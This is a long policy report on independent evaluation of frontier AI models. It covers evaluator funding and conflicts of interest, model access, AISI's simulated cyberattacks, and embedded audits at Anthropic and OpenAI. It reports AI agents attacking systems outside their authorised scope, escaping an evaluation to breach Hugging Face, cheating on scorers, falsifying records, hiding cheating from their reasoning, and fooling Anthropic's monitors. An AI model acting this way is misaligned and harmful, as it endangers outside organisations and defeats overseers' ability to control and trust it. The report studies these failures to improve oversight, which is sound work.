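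METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It accepted no payment from OpenAI when two of its employees and a third researcher investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

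That is a good reason for METR to disclose its donors' interests in AI companies. But METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic cast doubt on what the company had said in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. This counts against the suspicion of bias, though one unwelcome finding doesn't prove that METR is impartial.

Even when an evaluator refuses payment, the developer still chooses it. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A developer could invite only the evaluators it expects to be lenient, and outsiders would never learn which ones it had passed over. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards. In many cases it can also approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI has to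 keep out people who might leak its secrets, but it could use background checks for that and be required to give reasons for each person it refuses.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises more doubts. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation. The two companies were already commercial partners, as Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group built around its Claude models, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A highly critical report from Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's sales. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is probably an advantage, as Anthropic claims, but Accenture gains it from the same kind of work that creates the conflict.

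This doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient. The companies could reduce the risk by keeping Faculty's budget and bonuses separate from Claude sales and by publishing how much the joint business earns. Illinois law forbids a compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the company it audits, so Accenture would need to find out whether the joint business counts as one before taking on Anthropic's audit there.

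An evaluator whose owners might one day sell to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if they have already refused an offer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which thezvi took as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought it looked much like contract work.

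*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave. An evaluator who still holds shares in a company, or hopes to work there later, has a reason to assess it leniently. A ban on hiring anyone from AI companies would exclude many of the people who know these systems best. An evaluation organization could instead keep recent employees of a company off assessments of that company, and require a waiting period before its staff join a company they have assessed.

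Even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer's permission to do its next assessment. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, with access to more models. Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's permission for the second assessment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" The developer can remove this pressure by guaranteeing access for the later assessment before the first one begins.

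### The evaluators' conditions and the companies' replies

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. Adan and colleagues summarise these as enough model access, computing power and time, and freedom over the scope, methods and presentation of results. They note that the standard applies only to evaluators who already have access, so it doesn't determine who gets it.

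On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter that dealt more directly with conflicts of interest. It called for embedded evaluators to meet at least three conditions: they should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, should have no other significant business with those companies, and should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which is not a frontier developer, but the joint business group appears to break the second condition. Only the contract could show whether Faculty meets the third.

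Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic may add other evaluators. Anthropic is also discussing pilots that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI said it would keep working with several independent groups to build a healthy field. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

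Using several evaluators helps, because a lenient report is more likely to stand out beside a strict one. But none of these replies deals with the joint business that Accenture and Anthropic already run.

### Pooled funds, levies and licences

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, the top companies spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. With so few evaluators, though, rotation might replace a team that knows a company's systems with one that has to learn them.

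A company could also leave a voluntary fund, and would have most reason to do so after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has some protection against this. Meta paid $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust it cannot revoke. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory by law. A separate administrator, governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators, would collect the fees and assign an evaluator to each job. A company could object that the evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose its own. The administrator would keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto those tests. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding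 more faults.

This plan deals with both payment and selection, but it requires legislation, and the administrator would have to compare technical bids in a field with few agreed standards. The developer would still control who can examine its models unless the law also required it to give the assigned evaluator access.

Finance has strong examples of what goes wrong when evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a bias towards management. The Enron case is most relevant to the Accenture arrangement, because the danger came from the auditor's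 other business with the same client.

The evidence for pooled funds is weaker. The United States never introduced one for auditors after Enron. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies pay fees to a board that inspects auditors, but the companies still hire and pay their auditors. Pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their drugs. Kalkar and colleagues use both fee systems as models. Both show that a compulsory fee can work, but neither involves a fund that assigns private evaluators to the companies they examine.

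Britain's financial regulator uses a simpler method. It can require a firm to undergo and pay for an independent review, and it can appoint the reviewer itself. The European Commission could do something similar for AI, since it can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

Governments could also accredit evaluators, as Soder and Oueslati suggest, or license them as verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. Fathom devised the licensing scheme and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so it has a stake in the idea.

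A licence can exclude evaluators who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't remove the pressure to please a paying client. Credit rating agencies were government-designated before 2008 and still gave top ratings to risky securities. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own licensed verification organisation, so the same problem could return unless the licensing rules also covered how these organisations are chosen and paid.

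Licensing also requires a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Kalkar and colleagues concede that AI evaluation doesn't yet have the necessary standards for competence or valid methods. They would start with what officials can check now, such as technical expertise and quality controls, and license each evaluator only for certain kinds of work. Inspectors would then review a random sample of assessments, as well as those with the most serious consequences and those that had drawn credible complaints. Initial requirements that were too strict could shut out new evaluators while the field is still short of them, but requirements that were too loose would give weak evaluators an official endorsement.

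A developer can protect its evaluators' independence before a law requires it. The company in the hospital case could put three years of fees into a trust that it can't revoke and ask a university with no financial ties to it to choose an evaluator from those who answer a public call. It could also guarantee the evaluator the same access to its next two models, regardless of the findings in the first report.

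## Giving outside evaluators what they need to test a model

Even a skilled, independent evaluator will learn little from a weak early version of a model, or from a strong version that refuses every dangerous request. Before an outside test, the developer and evaluator have to agree on which version to test, how much of its inner workings the evaluator can see, and how much time and computing power the evaluator will get. They also have to keep the model from harming anyone during the test. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each ran tests in which models acted against real organisations.

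### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code sets out the resources a company must give its own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outside evaluators. They include access, "as appropriate", to the model's reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers must also get relevant information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), training data and past test results. The computing budget must allow long runs, several runs at once and repeats. Engineers must be available to fix bugs and catch refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

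The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. A company could defend a shorter period for a routine test, while a new method may need longer. The time has to cover adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so the company should start counting on the day the evaluator can run the model. Background checks, which the Code requires for anyone who might gain access to an unreleased model's weights, should be done before that day.

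The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers without express permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test questions, or fix only the faults the evaluator found and leave similar ones in place.

"As appropriate" lets the company withhold deeper access in some cases. But Appendix 3.4 also requires access adequate for a rigorous test, so a company that offers only the public version must be able to explain why that was enough. METR (2025) has released example wording that any developer may copy for a framework under the Code, including a section on evaluation resources.

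### Choosing the version

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and a later checkpoint can be much more capable than an earlier one. AISI tested a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint did better in simulated cyberattacks and warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what AI can do.

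An evaluator who waits for the final version may have only a few days to test it. The developer can avoid this by supplying an early checkpoint for setting up and debugging the tests, then the release version for the actual evaluation. If the model changes again, the evaluator can rerun a few of the hardest tasks on both versions.

An outside test should also cover the model with its safeguards, to see how well they work, and without them, to see what the model can do if they fail. When AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those protections affect what a customer can do with the model today, but they would not help if someone stole the weights or found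 a way past them.

### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator with access only to outputs sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. In the hospital case, this shows whether the model on sale will help a criminal. If the model refuses to attack the copied network, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but nothing about whether the model could break in.

To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without safety training, often called a "helpful-only" model. The developer may also have to switch off its classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. If the unprotected model completes eight of the ten steps in an attack, the developer knows that only its safeguards keep a criminal from getting this help, and it can decide how strong they need to be.

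Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works out what to do, can show why it acted as it did. In a simulation AISI ran in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked a target, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the model had asked a person and misunderstood the answer.

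Not all developers share these traces. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This left the researchers with less evidence about GPT-5 when they also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use.

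Evaluators can miss things even with full traces. In another set of tests, AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often left the cheating out of their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. OpenAI similarly wrote after testing GPT-6 Astra that the field needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

Access to a model's internals lets an evaluator look for things that don't appear in the model's output. The Code mentions logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model responds to a certain request with a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful one, but an evaluator with the logits can calculate its probability directly. If customers made that request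 a million times, they would get the harmful answer about 100 times.

The Code also mentions activations and gradients. Activations are the values inside the model as it processes text. If a pattern of activations appears whenever the model recognises a test, an evaluator can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. Gradients show how a small change to the input would alter the output, so an evaluator can use them to search methodically for prompts that defeat a safeguard. These methods can mislead, since the activation pattern may represent something other than recognising a test.

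Deeper access also makes theft easier, so the Code tells companies to add security measures when they grant it. For example, a company can let evaluators run their calculations on its servers without giving them a copy of the weights.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they are testing. Seeing the model's outputs is enough to test whether customers can misuse it, because a criminal who buys access gets nothing more. A company that wants outsiders to confirm that its model isn't sandbagging, or hiding a dangerous skill, should give them the model's reasoning traces and let them fine-tune it.

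### Time and computing power in practice

Twenty business days is four weeks, at least twice the 10 to 14 days' notice that an evaluator described to NPR. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so outsiders can seldom check how long an evaluator had. AISI's posts on Mythos Preview give the number of attempts and the computing limits, but not how many days AISI had the model.

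Computing limits can affect a test result as much as the model does. Evaluators often set these limits in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the newest models were still improving when they reached the limit. For a set of short hacking tasks, it allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that this lower limit understates what the models can do, so a developer that wants to rule out a risk needs results from tests with a high limit.

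The token limit in a test can greatly affect the result. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped the attack about 3% of the way through, and the model would have seemed unable to break in.

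GPT-6 Astra, the older model, typically needed 42.6 hours per attempt. Twelve such attempts would take three weeks if run one after another, which is longer than many evaluators get, but about two days if run all at once. At a typical cost of $429 each, they would cost around $5,100 in total. The developer can therefore save an evaluator weeks, at little cost, by raising the limit on how many copies of the model the evaluator may run at the same time.

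More computing power can't replace the work of preparing a test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Four weeks is enough for an evaluator that already has a suitable test to adapt, but a developer that wants outsiders to build a new one has to involve them many months before release.

### AISI's simulated attacks on company networks

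AISI began with networks that had no defenders. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

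In May the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That looks like twice the success rate, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten give an interval from 11% to 60%, and six in ten give one from 31% to 83%. The two checkpoints could therefore be equally good. If they were, the newer one would have had at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

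The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely. The formula shows only that the rise from three to six can't prove the improvement by itself. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in three of ten according to AISI's post in May.

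In April, AISI had warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It built Zero Energy with much stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt. The table shows the full count from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with the earlier results.

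| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May count) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
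| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. A dozen attempts are enough to establish a difference that large, but not to show which of the two Astra models is more reliable.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, because they had no internet access and no human partner, and AISI regards the results as a minimum. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

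A second evaluator, the security firm Irregular, found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category, "Elite". A developer that had commissioned only one of these tests could have formed a very different view of what its model still could not do.

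### What GPT-6 Astra did without permission

AISI's September test measured how often GPT-6 Astra would carry out attacks it had not been authorised to make. AISI gave the model a hacking task in a simulation that also contained targets outside the agreed limits. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

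OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its system card, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI's simulation used the kind of work its staff do every day, while AISI set a difficult hacking task on which breaking the rules could help. The 29.2% reflects skill as well as willingness, since a less capable model might attempt the same attack and fail. But Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general, including deceiving software developers, so greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation. A company deciding how closely to supervise the model should give more weight to AISI's result, because a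 rare serious breach can do more damage than many small ones. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them.

### CAISI and the international network

AISI and its American counterpart have tested models together since 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that it trails the leading closed American models.

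Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test an open model like Kimi K3, and they can examine its internals as deeply as they like. But they usually test it after release, when nobody can withdraw it. A separate AISI study found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if outside evaluators find a dangerous skill in a closed model, the same skill may be available in an open model, without any safeguards, within about half a year.

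The international network of AI institutes has published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later ones. The second covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the third covered AI agents. When tested in Kiswahili, models sometimes gave partial instructions for harmful acts while adding a disclaimer, which a test in English alone would not have revealed.

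The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the last two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. No runs are documented for Canada or Kenya. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Fluent speakers were most likely to notice such errors, but Kenya's institute had no control over the scoring tools and no Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

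### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Both tested models that were already released, using the developer API with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

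A competitor has skills and computing power that few non-profits can match, and it brings tests that the developer hasn't used to train its model. But it also has commercial reasons to find fault, or to go easy on a rival that will soon be testing its models in return. Each company's tests may also have favoured its own models, since its staff had been correcting the faults those tests find. Both companies tested models that were already released, so the results came too late to affect the release decision. Competitors are a useful addition to independent evaluators, but they aren't independent in the ordinary sense.

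### Tests that reached real organisations

To find out what a capable attacker could do with a model, evaluators switch off its safeguards and tell it to break into something. If the test network is connected to the internet, the model may attack real systems.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration error had left an outside partner's testing environment connected to the internet. The agents that breached Hugging Face that month had broken out of an internal OpenAI evaluation.

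AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents in ten of them had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

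Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, overstepping in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to other settings, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without restricting their network access. With unrestricted access and the classifiers disabled, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. He is right about the setup, and AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but the difference between the two models suggests that the setup wasn't the only cause.

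AISI identified several other causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't succeed within the rules. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which networks to attack and named some that were off limits, but had not explained how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

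### Changes to testing practice

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding network controls to its simulations, and monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the agreed limits during a test. Before a test, staff make additional checks that the model can solve the task by the intended route. AISI is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy without internet access.

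Clearer instructions are worth writing, but the September simulation showed that they can't contain a model by themselves. The network has to block the forbidden action whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Testing a model without internet access is less realistic, because real attackers can download tools and look up newly discovered flaws. An evaluator can restore much of the realism by copying the tools and documents the model is likely to need onto a server inside the test network. The evaluator also has to remove clues about where the model is running. AISI once placed an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform, and despite precautions the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a person operating it.

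AISI's September test of Astra was a safer way to learn from such incidents. Its staff drew on what they knew about earlier misbehaviour to design a simulation in which models could repeat it without reaching real people. AISI thinks it can expand this method a great deal, but warns that tests based on past incidents won't find kinds of failure no model has yet shown.

Under the EU Code, the developer may not analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, which complicates live monitoring. The evaluator can do the monitoring itself or let the developer watch only the connections leaving the test network, which would reveal an escape without exposing the test questions. The contract should name a person on each side who can stop the test at any hour, and state who will warn the affected organisations if a model escapes.

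## Placing evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses. These tests can show what the model is able to do, but not what the developer lets it do inside the company. Developers also use their models internally, as agents that write code, run experiments and help to train and monitor other models. An API test doesn't reveal which systems these agents can reach, who watches them, or what happens after an alarm, and Charnock and colleagues argue that the risk from internal use depends on all three.

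Suppose the company in the hospital case uses 500 copies of its model to write code, and outsiders have found that the model completes eight of the ten steps in an attack. They would get the same result whether the company kept those copies in a sealed environment or gave them the passwords to the servers that store the model's weights.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access as employees, usually on the company's premises. They can test live systems, read internal records and question the staff who run the systems. A developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, and it would soon be out of date, because staff keep changing the AI agents' tools and permissions.

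Some problems are no longer visible by the time an outside test begins. A model may show signs of deception halfway through training and then stop, either because training removed the behavior or because the model learned to keep it out of its written reasoning. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints and training data has some chance of telling which. A model a company builds only for its own use may never get an outside test, since a planned release usually prompts one.

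### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. He spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic applies to its own agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout. He wrote a 26-page private report for the company, and METR published his main findings in May.

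Rein found several flaws that were new to Anthropic. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, an agent could obtain a small amount of unmonitored computing power, and he could reliably fool the monitors. He suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. He wrote that many were easy to guess, but many others were far from obvious to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours.

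METR nevertheless concluded that none of this severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One reason was that the models of the time were bad at finding such weaknesses. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got about 19 right (59%), and random guessing would do at least as well 19% of the time. A human specialist scored about 90%, though on only 12 of the questions.

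That reassurance may not last. Rein wrote that much of his confidence depended on the models lacking information about how the monitoring worked. He expected that a misaligned model could get away with critical attacks if Anthropic trained it on the relevant code.

He also expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but to miss many others. Suppose the monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others. Over ten attacks, it would have an 89% chance of catching at least one, but on average eight would succeed. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage an agent can do before the first alarm.

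One person examined part of one company's safeguards, and METR's account mentions no test of how staff handle the alarms. The exercise contributed to METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

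### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the agents' attack on Hugging Face to attempts to cheat on a test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the flaw an agent is told to use. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers, but their reasoning shows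 they expected the scorer to check how they got them, a check OpenAI had not built.

The investigators also described what had happened inside OpenAI beforehand. Agents were already leaving one another messages in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next day. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these cybersecurity tests. An outsider with only API access could not have discovered any of this.

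Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs. The team also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour. Its findings therefore explain the attack but can't show whether OpenAI has prevented another.

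OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote. The investigators also received the messages and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

The investigators' visit was planned for two days, and for their first report they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. Until the third visit, they thought the name of a leading agent referred to a phase of a project. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have published with about a fifth of the transcripts and at least one basic misreading.

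Even six days was short, since METR had said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

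METR also faced pressure because it relies on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this influenced some judgments during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A body with a legal right to enter companies would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What three people could read in six days

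If each investigator read for ten hours a day, the team would have 180 hours in total. The message board held about 63,000 separate messages, plus files. Glancing at each message once for ten seconds would take 175 hours, leaving five hours for the files and all other work.

METR describes the transcripts as often running to many millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 975 million words. At 250 words a minute, three people reading for a combined 180 hours would get through 2.7 million words, which is fewer than four transcripts, or 0.3% of the total. Reading them all would take the team about six years without a day off.

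The investigators therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. At their request, OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

The AI agents then produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the team to check properly. One agent missed a large part of the data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis didn't make clear that an attacking agent was acting maliciously when it used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing. A second AI reviewer suggested that this analysis might have been too harsh, because the other attacking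 agents had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. Using another developer's model would avoid this conflict, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's product process its confidential records.

Random sampling partly solves the problem of scale. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A team can estimate how common a behaviour is in the same way. If it reads 100 random transcripts and finds no example, it can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3% of all the transcripts.

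But a sample would probably miss the single agent that first found the stolen credentials, so investigators also need good search tools. They can't fully trust the records either, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found, though, were small and easy to spot.

### What to examine and how

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with three areas of a company's internal AI use: agent monitoring, limits on what agents can access, and model alignment.

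To assess monitoring, evaluators check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how often they recognise harm, and whether staff act on alarms in time. These rates multiply, so if monitors cover 95% of the activity, flag 80% of the harmful actions in it, and staff respond to 90% of those flags in time, the company stops only 68% of harmful actions. Rein tested coverage and accuracy. Outside evaluators also need to examine how staff handle alarms, because Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated human review in its own system. The main drawback is that companies change their monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date.

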